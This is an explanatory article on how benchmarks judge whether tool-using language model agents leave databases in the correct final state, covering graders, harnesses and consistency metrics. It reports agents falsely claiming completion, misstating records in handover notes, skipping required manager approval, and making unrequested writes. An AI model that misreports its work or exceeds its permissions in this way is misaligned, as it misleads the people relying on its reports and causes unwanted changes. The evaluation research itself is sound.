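# How reliably tool-using language model agents complete multi-step tasks and reach correct final states

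## What a tool-using agent does and what a final state is

A tool-using language model agent is a program in which a large language model operates other software. Some of the text the model produces consists of structured requests, such as a request to look up an order or issue a refund, which ordinary code carries out. Typical jobs include changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim and giving an employee access to an application. Unlike a chatbot that only gives answers, an agent changes databases, files and accounts, so checking whether it did its job requires inspecting them.

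People often check the tools' replies and the agent's own report instead of the final state, because these are easier to get. Both can look fine even when the records are wrong. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 507 simulated business tasks and found that many failed attempts ended normally, after valid calls that had changed the records.

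### The agent loop

A run starts with a user's request and a list of tools, which are operations that the surrounding software offers the model. *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, gives each tool a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines its arguments. The model receives these descriptions as part of its input.

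OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange between application and model into five steps. The application sends the model the request and the tool list. The model returns a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. The application, not the model, runs the tool's code. It then sends the output back to the model along with everything that came before. The model answers with a final response or with further tool calls, in which case the cycle repeats.

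Many systems check an agent's proposed action before executing it. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, retrieves what it needs from memory and proposes an action. Code then validates the proposal before executing it and updating the memory. Validation may only confirm that the arguments fit the schema, or it may compare the proposal with company policy.

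Between calls, the model has only its context, the text it receives at each step, and no live view of the records. MCP keeps no session either, so a tool that creates a shopping basket returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into every later call about the basket. The model has to copy identifiers of customers, orders and items in the same way. The protocol treats them as ordinary strings, so a well-formed identifier for the wrong record is still a valid argument.

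Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the system that controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, how the run recovers from failures and when it may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires four elements: the loop, an interface to tools, management of the context, and at least one control mechanism that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. In testing, an evaluation harness runs an agent through test tasks and grades the results. De Macedo distinguishes it from an agent harness, which acts during the task rather than judging it afterwards.

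### State, calls and claims

The state is whatever the databases, files and connected services contain at a given moment, and the final state is what they contain when the agent stops. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the final state the "outcome". In its example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

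A read call looks something up and a write call changes something. *StateForge* (2026), a method for generating training environments for agents, tests whether tools match these labels by recording the state before and after each call. A read must leave the state unchanged, a write must stay within its declared scope, and environments with failures that can't be repaired are discarded. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can label a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, but a post about these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) treats them all as hints, because a server can mark a tool read-only and still delete files with it. A workplace of any size uses both kinds of call. The simulated retailer in Li and colleagues' benchmark has 17 read tools and 16 write tools over 22 database tables. Tasks there take 4.4 actions on average, and tasks in the benchmark's travel domain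 take 8.8.

A call succeeds when the tool accepts it and returns no error. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two kinds of error. A protocol error usually means that the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error means that the tool ran into a problem, such as a failed outside service, a date in the past or a business rule that forbade the operation. The tool reports execution errors with a flag in its reply. If the flag is missing, the software treats the call as successful, according to MCP's reference for its Kotlin library. A successful call therefore does not show that the intended effect occurred. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) calls a tool callable if an agent can select the operation, fill in a valid request and receive a valid reply, but this does not establish what the agent can safely infer when execution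 becomes uncertain.

A postcondition is a statement about the state that must be true after an action or at the end of the task. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) pairs each action with a read-only check of the state that returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" covers systems in which a change takes time to become visible. A completion claim is the agent's report that the task is done, usually in its last message.

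### A refund that goes wrong

Suppose a customer, Mara, asks a shop's support desk to refund the smaller of the two lamps in order 5108. She is keeping the other. The order contains an Aster lamp (item A1, €38) and a Corvo lamp (item C4, €54), and the Corvo is smaller. The order record gives only names and prices, but the agent can look up each lamp's height in the shop's catalogue with a tool called `get_product`. The agent makes four tool calls.

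| Call | Kind | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| `find_customer(email="mara@example.com")` | read | success; customer C-310, open ticket T-902 |
| `get_order(order_id="5108")` | read | success; A1 Aster lamp €38, C4 Corvo lamp €54, both delivered |
| `refund_item(order_id="5108", item_id="A1")` | write | success; refund R-77 |
| `close_ticket(ticket_id="T-902")` | write | success |

It then writes to Mara: "I have refunded the smaller lamp from order 5108 and closed your ticket." It picked the cheaper lamp without opening the catalogue. The records are now as follows.

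| Record | Before the run | What the request required | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, Aster lamp | no refund | no refund | refund of €38 |
| C4, Corvo lamp | no refund | refund of €54 | no refund |
| Ticket T-902 | open | closed | closed |

All four calls succeeded and the agent reported the job done, but the final state is wrong in two places. The Corvo has no refund, and the refund for the Aster is a collateral change, meaning a change to the state that the task did not ask for. The agent's message is therefore a false success, a completion claim that the final state contradicts. A supervisor reading the conversation would have no reason to doubt the message, because it repeats Mara's own description of the lamp. The closed ticket matches the request, but closing it removed the one record that might have brought a person back to the case.

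A postcondition catches this error only if it comes from Mara's request rather than the agent's call. The third call named item A1, and A1 does have a refund, so a checker that takes its postcondition from the call would return true. A checker that takes it from Mara's request (a refund on C4, none on A1) would return false. Li and colleagues include partial refunds among their retail tasks and note that tests of call validity cannot catch the right operation performed on the wrong entity.

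### The formal picture

Researchers commonly model such a run as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of acting step by step on incomplete information. The system starts in a state *s*₀. At each step *t* the agent takes an action *a*ₜ, which may change the state:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

A read call leaves the state unchanged. The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, such as a tool's reply, rather than the state *s*ₜ itself, and chooses its next action based on the history (*o*₀, *a*₀, …, *o*ₜ). When the run stops after *n* steps, a test *V*(*s*ₙ) returns 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise. The code that computes *V* is called a state grader.

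The state in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, has two parts. One is a database that the agent can read and write only through tool calls, and the other is the user's side of the conversation. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains that the database tools are deterministic but messages to the user are not. The same tool call on the same records always has the same effect, whereas another language model plays the user and may reveal the user's request a little at a time.

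In Mara's case, the heights of the lamps were part of the initial state *s*₀, but no observation contained them. The agent could have obtained them with one more read call. Often, under partial observation, an agent could retrieve the missing fact, but nothing in the replies so far shows that it matters.

Li and colleagues build the final test as a product of separate checks, each worth 0 or 1:

*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

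For the refund, *c*₁ could require a €54 refund on the Corvo, *c*₂ no refund on the Aster, and *c*₃ a closed ticket. The run passes only the third check, so it scores 0 × 0 × 1 = 0. A single failed check is enough to fail an attempt. Their checks can also inspect a record of side effects, and in 30 of the 507 tasks they cover the agent's final message too. The agent is mostly free to choose its route to the final state. In one *τ-bench* task, it passes if its only write returns a specific item, with the refund going to a specific payment card, and its messages contain two specific amounts. It can make any number of read calls along the way.

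### Execution control, knowledge and reasoning

Quite different repairs could have saved Mara's refund. *Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers one useful way to distinguish them. Wang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, looked for ways to improve design workflows of more than 200 steps without changing the language model. They traced failures to control structure, which let errors pass unnoticed from one step to the next, and to knowledge supply, which failed to get facts to the steps that needed them. The second problem arose because users phrase requests in business language while the knowledge base uses developers' language.

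Execution control is the part of the harness that orders, blocks, records, retries and checks actions. In ZTE's system, a state machine allows only the transitions that the workflow declares, and a gate at the end of each activity can send the work back up to three times. Execution control for the refund agent could, for example, prevent `refund_item` from running until Mara has confirmed a named item. If the application already has the order number, OpenAI's guide recommends the more drastic step of defining `submit_refund()` with no arguments and letting code fill in the number. If Mara had picked her lamp from a list on the shop's website, code could have supplied the item too, and the model could not have named the wrong one.

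An agent's knowledge is the information it has in its weights or receives about the domain, its rules and its tools. A developer could give the refund agent more knowledge by printing the lamps' heights in the order record, or by telling it in its instructions that the catalogue lists dimensions. Neither change alters the model or prevents the agent from making any call it could make before.

Reasoning is the inference the model does while working, including any extra computation it spends on thinking. To add reasoning, the shop would switch to a model that draws better inferences, or let the current one think more before each call, with the same instructions and tools. The model might then work out that the order record is not enough to tell which lamp is smaller, and look the lamps up or ask Mara. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns reasoning entirely to the model, and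 execution, memory and logging to the harness.

### Where the three overlap

The extra thinking in the reasoning repair helps by leading the agent to look up a missing fact. If an agent does better with more time to think, some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge it fetched along the way. The harness, which controls execution, can also set how much the agent reasons. Xu describes agents that run low-risk reads with little deliberation and do more verification before a payment or another irreversible write.

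The categories overlap most for rules, which can serve as knowledge or as execution control. Suppose a shop's handbook tells staff to confirm the item with the customer before any refund. The rule is knowledge if it is written in the agent's instructions, where the model may overlook it. It is execution control if code refuses `refund_item` without a recorded confirmation. *LedgerAgent* (2026) combines the two forms. Its harness stores the results of read calls in a structured ledger, checks each proposed write against that ledger, and returns the reason for any rejection to the model. In one retail task, the model used such a reason to correct the argument and finished correctly. The refusal was execution control, the reason attached to it was knowledge, and the model's correction of the call was reasoning.

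A rule can be given to an agent as text or enforced by the harness, and experiments can test the two separately. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compared a version of an agent that received the status of each step as a text checklist with one whose harness refused any call that conflicted with that status. The harness blocked 63 calls, all but one of them attempts to repeat a finished step, and in 22 of the 29 turns affected the agent tried again after a refusal. A checklist could not have stopped those calls, but the harness did not stop every unrequested action either. When a requested step had unfinished prerequisites, the agent sometimes carried those out unasked and then did the step. The harness allowed this because no call conflicted with the status of the steps when it arrived.

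Code enforces only the rules that someone has put into it. Before their redesign, Wang and colleagues found that 7 of 12 files of review rules were empty, and that the system automatically passed any work checked against those files.

Pan and colleagues write a harness's policy as an ordinary document, with clauses such as "do not finalize without evidence from the target file". A language model interprets the document and directs other model-driven agents, while tests, parsers and sandboxing remain in code. The code counts as execution control under De Macedo's criterion because it works whether or not the model obeys. The clauses are harder to classify, because they bind the agent doing the work more firmly than advice in its own instructions would but still depend on another model following them.

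## How a benchmark decides whether the final state is correct

A benchmark has a set of tasks and a grader that decides which attempts succeeded. Early benchmarks of tool use mostly graded the agent's tool calls. Developers listed the calls a correct run should contain, and code compared the agent's calls with that list. This works well for a task that needs one call, but on longer tasks it penalises agents that reach the right result with different calls.

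*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulated office. The agent had to add a task to a project board named "Front end". It first asked for "Front End", the tool returned a message that only "Front end" existed, and the agent repeated the call with the right name. The project database ended up correct, but a grader that compares calls could have failed the run because of the extra call.

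Styles and colleagues therefore graded outcomes. Their simulated office has five databases, and for each of the 690 tasks, code computes what all five should contain at the end. An attempt passes if the databases match, whatever tool calls the agent made. A failed attempt that changed the databases also counts as a side effect. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) reran the tasks on 24 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of tasks and caused side effects in 1.9%. These figures imply that about 13 of its 16 failures left wrong changes in the databases, which for this model contradicts Styles and Miller's conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways.

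The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench*, also from 2024, multiplies two results, each 0 or 1:

*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output

One score is 1 if the final database is identical to the one in the answer key, and another is 1 if the agent's messages contain certain required strings, such as an amount of money. Comparing databases only works if each task has a single correct outcome. If the simulated customer's instructions don't mention a payment card, for example, the customer may name a different card each time, and the final databases will differ. The developers therefore reworded the instructions after watching trial runs. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that the agent rarely or never solved.

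### Three designs for a state grader

A benchmark that requires the final database to match an expected one exactly fails a run for any side effect, even one that nobody foresaw. It also fails a run for any harmless difference.

Task-specific tests are more tolerant. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested agents on the business platforms ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. Their validators query the platform after the run to check that the requested record exists with the right values. They also query it before the run, so that no task can pass if the agent does nothing. Any other changes the agent makes don't affect the result.

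Other benchmarks also check that the agent made no forbidden changes outside the task. Thinkingbox, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, runs code that extracts the side effects from the initial state, the final state and the record of the run. *V* is the product of all the checks, including the tests on these side effects, so one forbidden change makes the score 0.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) applies the same rule to 555 customer-management tasks. In one run, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155, so the fourth check failed and the result was 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Across the sixteen systems tested, 650 runs passed the check on the agent's reply but failed overall.

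Checking that a system respected prohibitions can't replace testing whether it did the requested work. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, systems given tasks with prohibitions respected them in 91.2% of trials but passed every check in only 66.8%. In most failed trials, therefore, the system broke no prohibition but did not do the requested work properly.

Mara's refund shows how the designs differ. Suppose the shop's rules require the agent to confirm the item with her before issuing the refund. The table gives the verdict on four possible runs, all of which refund the right lamp, the Corvo, and close the ticket.

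| Run | List of expected calls | Exact database | Requested state only | Requested state plus prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rejected call on the way | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| A second refund, on the Aster | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| A harmless note on the refund that the answer key lacks | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| No confirmation from Mara | pass | pass | pass | pass |

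The results in the last column depend on what the test's author thought to forbid. If nobody had written a check on the Aster, the second run would pass in that column too.

### What state graders let through

Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that their validators check for the requested state but not for other changes. To estimate how much the validators missed, they audited every state-changing request in 2,911 runs by agents that write terminal commands and 2,914 runs by agents that use ready-made MCP tools.

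The audit looked for duplicates in 200 attempts at tasks that each required one new record. Terminal agents created a second record in two attempts, and tool-using agents in none. One of those two attempts still passed because the validator checked only whether a matching problem report existed. The task required one report, and the agent had created two, PRB0040003 and PRB0040004. The audit also covered tasks that only requested information, where agents had no reason to write anything. Terminal agents wrote something in 9 of 465 attempts and tool-using agents in 2 of 466. In the clearest case, the agent only had to read the access token for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace the token.

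These rates are low, but the audit could not have found an error like Mara's. It counted duplicate records in tasks that asked for a new record and any writes in tasks that asked for none, so it did not cover writes to the wrong existing record. It also examined the agents' requests and the platforms' replies instead of comparing the records before and after. The tasks were short and each involved one platform, so an unwanted write affected one record. Bechard and colleagues expect more damage where business rules automatically trigger further changes.

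Some graders also pass attempts that accomplish nothing. *Veritas* (2026) reports 23 tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, on which an agent that does nothing gets full marks, because the grader had no expected calls to check and no information that the agent's messages had to contain. In Styles and colleagues' simulated office, 18% of tasks require no change, such as a request to cancel the meetings on a day that has none, so an agent that crashed at the start would pass them. *VerifierBench* (2026) excluded 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, because the code that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

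### Corrupt success

A correct database also does not show that the agent followed the rules. *τ-bench* acknowledges that an agent could process a return without the confirmation that the policy requires and still earn full reward. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls such a run a corrupt success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) notes that a run cannot be both a corrupt success and a false success, because a false success ends in the wrong state.

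Cao and colleagues ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of *τ-bench*, four times per task. They then gave GPT-5 the policy, the answer key and the full transcript of each run, and had it judge six things:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether its claims about its own actions matched its tool calls
- whether it reported retrieved data accurately
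- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

Each verdict is 0 or 1, and the stricter score multiplies all six by the benchmark's own result.

| Model | Retail, original | Retail, stricter | Airline, original | Airline, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

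On airline tasks, the share of successes that contained a violation ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. The stricter score also changed the order of the models. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the original score but lost to it on the stricter one.

These figures depend on a language model's judgement, and GPT-5 judged some of its own runs. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 reported violations by hand and agreed with 134. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had labelled corrupt and confirmed 94 to 95% of them, depending on the model. Most of the reported violations are therefore real, but the number the judge missed is unknown because the manual checks covered only what it had flagged.

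The violations also vary widely in severity, but they all count equally in the score. For Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, more than half of the violations in the airline runs were misstatements of policy or data rather than forbidden actions. In one run, Kimi-K2-Thinking updated a booking correctly in the database but told the customer that the 11 pm flight left at 5 pm.

Some misstatements could lead to wrong records later. In one test, a customer with regular membership told GPT-5 that she was a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as regular, but called her a Gold member in its handover note to a human colleague. The run passed because GPT-5 had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. A colleague who trusted the note could have paid her compensation she wasn't owed.

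### Grading the path

Some researchers want to grade the whole sequence of calls as well as the final state. In *CORE*, Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025) argue that checking only the final state can miss two kinds of danger. First, an agent may transfer money to the wrong account and then reverse the transfer. The final balances are correct, but a network failure between the two calls would have left the money in the wrong account. Second, the recorded state may be too coarse to show the harm. For example, a sensor that reports only whether a plant has been watered cannot show that an agent briefly overwatered it.

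*CORE* represents each task as a finite automaton, a map of states and the calls allowed in each. The allowed routes without detours are the reference paths, and a call that the automaton does not allow at that point counts as harmful. Code removes reads and other calls that change nothing from the agent's path, then scores its similarity to the closest reference path:

PC = 1 − 2*d* / (|*x*| + |*y*| + *d*)

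Here |*x*| and |*y*| are the lengths of the two paths, and *d* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Suppose the reference path for Mara is to refund the Corvo and then close the ticket. The original run refunded the Aster and then closed the ticket, which differs by one substitution, so *d* = 1 and PC = 1 − 2/(2 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. Four other measures cover the order of the calls, how early harmful calls came, how frequent they were, and how many calls the agent wasted.

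Unlike a pass/fail verdict, a graded score can distinguish a near miss from a run that went badly wrong. But the score of 0.6 includes credit for closing the ticket, and in Mara's case closing it made the error harder to find.

The usual objection to path-based grading is that many paths are legitimate. Whoever builds the automaton has to include every acceptable path, or an agent that takes one they left out will lose marks. This problem led Styles and colleagues to stop comparing calls, although *CORE* reduces it by ignoring reads and allowing several reference paths.

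Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, use no reference paths and instead check whether each call was executable when the agent made it. A call is executable if the tool exists, the arguments fit its schema, its preconditions hold, and any value carried over from an earlier step is available. Calls can come in any order if each one is executable. They sampled 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of multi-step tool use. When GPT-5.4 followed an unchecked plan, it reached the right outcome on 94% of the tasks, but every call was executable in only 47% of its runs. When a second model call checked the plan first, the share of runs in which every call was executable rose to 94%.

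Counting invalid calls cannot replace checking the final state. Mara's original run would get full marks because all four of its calls could run, while the agent that first typed "Front End" would lose marks for a harmless mistake. Bechard and colleagues' terminal agents would also score badly because the platforms refused 31% of their attempted writes, even though most of their runs ended in the requested state. The count is most useful where a failed attempt itself causes harm.

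Banerjee and colleagues check the steps an agent took only where the task depends on them. Of their 555 tasks, 164 require calls in a particular order. A prohibited call fails the run even if the tool rejected it, because the check covers what the agent tried to do.

### Correct work that graders reject

Graders also reject correct attempts. Two years after releasing their benchmark, Styles and Miller found such errors in it. In 56 tasks, the agent had to plot data from a given date onwards. Some agents ended the chart on the current day instead of the last day with data. The chart showed the same data, but the grader rejected it because its file name contained the end date. In other tasks, the prompt always read "more than" but the answer key was sometimes based on "less than", so agents that followed the prompt failed. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one.

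When an agent's output doesn't match the expected answer, it isn't always clear whether the agent or the benchmark is wrong. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines. It attributes 33.0% of the mismatched columns to errors in the benchmark. Of the 81 failed tasks, 67 contained at least one benchmark error, but only 12 contained no agent error. In one column, the agent's formula was right but every value was 100 times too small. *ELT-Bench-Verified* counts the column as correct and attributes the mismatch to a rigid evaluation script, but someone who expected percentages and received fractions might disagree. It deliberately leaves some ambiguous instructions in place because agents should be able to cope with them.

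Simulated users also introduce errors. In one airline run that Cao and colleagues describe, a customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a ticket, which the rules did not allow. The agent refused this and two other forbidden requests, then offered to book her a new flight, which the rules did allow. She accepted, but the model playing her included the end-of-conversation marker in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the booking. The agent passed because the answer key expected an unchanged database, and it would have failed if it had made the booking she accepted.

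*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) measured how often benchmarks wrongly pass or fail a run. Three experts reviewed 496 runs from four families of tool-use benchmarks, spending about 11 minutes on each, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). The researchers were proposing their own benchmark, so they had some interest in finding faults, and they reviewed only one model per benchmark. Still, an error rate this high could easily account for a gap of a few points between two agents.

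Replacing the state grader with a language model does not clearly improve grading. LiveMCPBench uses a model as the judge, and 23 evaluations of the same set-up produced scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. In their own benchmark, Vaghasiya and colleagues let code decide whether the required changes happened. A model judges only what code cannot test reliably, such as whether a message is clear, and it cannot overrule a failed state check.

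## How often agents reach the correct state, and how often they repeat it

On easier benchmarks, such as the simulated office that Styles and Miller reran, the best agents now leave the records correct almost every time. On harder benchmarks from 2026, the best agents succeed in 62% to 81% of attempts. Several of these harder benchmarks run each task more than once, and agents often fail a task that they completed on an earlier attempt.

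Thinkingbox has the most repetitions, with each model attempting each of its 507 tasks 20 times (10,140 attempts per model). Li and colleagues based the tasks on confidential support cases and replaced every person and record with an invented one. The tasks cover a retailer (98), a hotel company (104), a car insurer (100), the internal IT desk of an online bank (104), and the IT and HR desk of a consulting firm (101). Software resets the databases before each attempt, so nothing carries over. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the user. It always opens with the same message, but the wording of its later replies varies, and it gives some facts only if the agent asks. Attempts that end in a technical error count as failures.

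### What pass@k and pass^k measure

Suppose that an agent has a chance *θ* of completing a certain task correctly in one attempt, and that its attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *θ*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding in all *k* is *θ*^*k*. Averaging over the tasks gives the usual scores:

- pass@1 = average of *θ*
- pass@*k* = average of 1 − (1 − *θ*)^*k*
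- pass^*k* = average of *θ*^*k*

Pass@*k* is useful when someone can check several results and keep a good one, as a programmer does with a test suite. When each attempt changes real records, pass^*k* is more useful, because an agent that refunds the wrong lamp can try again, but the first refund stays until somebody reverses it.

Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ widely in pass^*k*. For example, an agent with a 0.7 chance of success on every task and an agent that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest both have a pass@1 of 0.7. If attempts are independent, the first agent's pass^*k* is 0.7^*k*, which falls as *k* grows, while the second agent's stays at 0.7.

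| Agent | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.70 | almost 1 | 0.0008 |
| Steady | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

These are the two extremes. Any agent with a pass@1 of 0.70 has a pass^20 somewhere between 0.7²⁰ and 0.7.

*The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Thinkingbox as testing whether agents can succeed twenty times in a row. This means repeating the same task from the same starting records, rather than serving twenty different customers. If twenty customers bring requests drawn at random from the benchmark, the steady agent and the erratic agent have the same chance of getting them all right, about 0.0008. The steady agent is still better to employ, because a company can find out through testing which tasks it fails and give those to people. Testing is much less informative for the erratic agent, which could fail on any task.

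### Two estimates from the same twenty attempts

Researchers cannot observe *θ*. They observe *c* successes in *n* attempts at a task and estimate the scores from those. For pass@*k*, Li and colleagues use the standard unbiased formula, which gives the right answer on average:

pass@*k* = average of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The formula gives the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts from the *n* that contain at least one success. When *k* and *n* are both 20, there is only one selection, so a task counts as 1 if the agent solved it at least once and 0 otherwise.

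There are two common formulas for pass^*k*. The developers of *τ-bench* introduced an unbiased one, which works out the share of selections that contain only successes:

pass^*k* = average of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Li and colleagues instead put the observed success rate in place of *θ*, which statisticians call a plug-in estimate:

pass^*k* = average of (*c*/*n*)^*k*

If an agent solved a task 19 times out of 20, the plug-in estimate of pass^20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The unbiased estimate is 0, because the only possible selection of 20 attempts includes the failure. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in formula because the unbiased one gives 0 for every task with fewer than *k* successes, so it barely separates weak models.

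The plug-in formula overestimates, on average, the chance that an agent succeeds every time. An agent with a true chance of 0.9 on a task has a 0.12 chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20, but the plug-in estimate from 20 attempts averages 0.26. The two formulas nearly agree when *k* is much smaller than *n*. For 19 successes in 20 attempts and *k* = 5, the plug-in formula gives 0.77 and the other gives 0.75.

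The choice of formula affects the published scores. Grok-4.3 solved no Thinkingbox task in all 20 attempts, yet it has a pass^20 of 0.72%, which comes entirely from tasks it solved in almost all of them.

### Fixed failures and unpredictable ones

The table gives results for six of the 18 models. "Reported pass^20" is the figure Li and colleagues publish. The next column is the unbiased estimate, which equals the share of tasks the model solved in all 20 attempts. The last three columns count tasks.

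| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Reported pass^20 | Unbiased pass^20 | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 25.2% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 45.6% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 13.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
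| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 7.5% | 38 | 415 | 54 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.38% | 45.96% | 0.72% | 0% | 0 | 233 | 274 |

Li and colleagues label every reported pass^20 as a plug-in estimate, but the figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241/507, which is the unbiased estimate. The other five figures are higher than the share of tasks solved every time, as expected of plug-in estimates. A plug-in estimate for Claude Opus 5 would be the same or higher, so the inconsistency does not make the model look more reliable.

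GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each fail a little over 4,200 of 10,140 attempts. About 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failures are on tasks it never solves, compared with 14% of Kimi-K3's. GPT-6 Astra therefore resembles the steady agent, as does Claude Opus 5, with 62% of its failures on such tasks. Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.4 are closer to the erratic agent.

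Broken tasks or wrong answer keys cannot be the main reason GPT-6 Astra never solved 147 tasks. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, so it must have solved at least 116 of those 147.

"Never" and "every time" also describe only these 20 attempts. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task would still fail all 20 about a third of the time, and one with a 95% chance would pass all 20 just as often. So some of the tasks in the outer columns belong in the middle one.

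Ranking the models by average success hides much of the difference in their consistency. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close to separate on pass@1 (95% confidence intervals of 62.8–70.2% and 62.2–68.5%), but Claude Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt for nearly twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), Microsoft's November follow-up on the 18 models, lists this difference in rankings as its first lesson.

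The follow-up also gives an example of erratic behaviour, in which a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room and company policy requires a manager's approval first. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller everything was done. A developer who tested this request only once would have had a one in four chance of missing the problem. After Microsoft trained the model further on other tasks, it left the booking alone in all 20 attempts, and the number of benchmark tasks it solved every time rose from 38 to 107.

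Some variation between attempts comes from the model, which picks its words partly at random, and some comes from the simulated user. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the simulated user's replies for claims the task did not support. The models flagged 6.33% of the replies, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flagged. In conversations with Qwen3.8-27B, the share flagged was 2.03%, so invented facts from the simulated user can explain little of that model's inconsistency.

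Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Claude Opus 5 scores 80.71% on retail tasks and 49.95% on hotel bookings. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scores 68.62% on retail and 8.30% on car insurance. Retail is the easiest domain on average and car insurance is the hardest, perhaps because online shops follow more standard procedures that appeared in the models' training data.

Thinkingbox may still be easier than real support work. Its simulated user cooperates, never changes its mind and never misremembers an order. Li and colleagues also left out cases with more than one defensible outcome.

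### Larger changes to the database

Most Thinkingbox tasks need only a handful of actions. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests that, when completed correctly, change an average of 24.9 database rows and as many as 221. The team, mostly at the Chinese technology company Tencent, built simulated versions of a gaming platform, a music service and a meeting application.

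A language model with full access to the database wrote the 323 tasks. For each task, it changed a copy of the database, and software recorded the difference as the answer key. The model then wrote a user request that identified the items by a rule, such as all the unavailable songs among the user's favourites, instead of listing them. The agent under test has no direct access to the database, so it has to find the songs with the ordinary search and listing tools, and it will miss some if it stops after the first page of results. An attempt fails if even one row is missing or extra.

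Kimi-K3 came first, with 73.79% of attempts correct. Each model had three attempts per task, and Kimi-K3 solved 87.62% of tasks at least once (pass@3) and 58.82% all three times (pass^3). It solved 190 tasks every time, 93 once or twice, and 40 never. With three attempts and *k* = 3, the unbiased formula for pass^*k* gives credit for a task only if all three attempts succeed.

Here too, the more accurate model is sometimes less consistent. Claude Opus 4.8 got 68.78% of attempts right, compared with 66.10% for Grok-4.5, but Grok-4.5 had the higher pass^3, at 52.32% compared with 50.81%.

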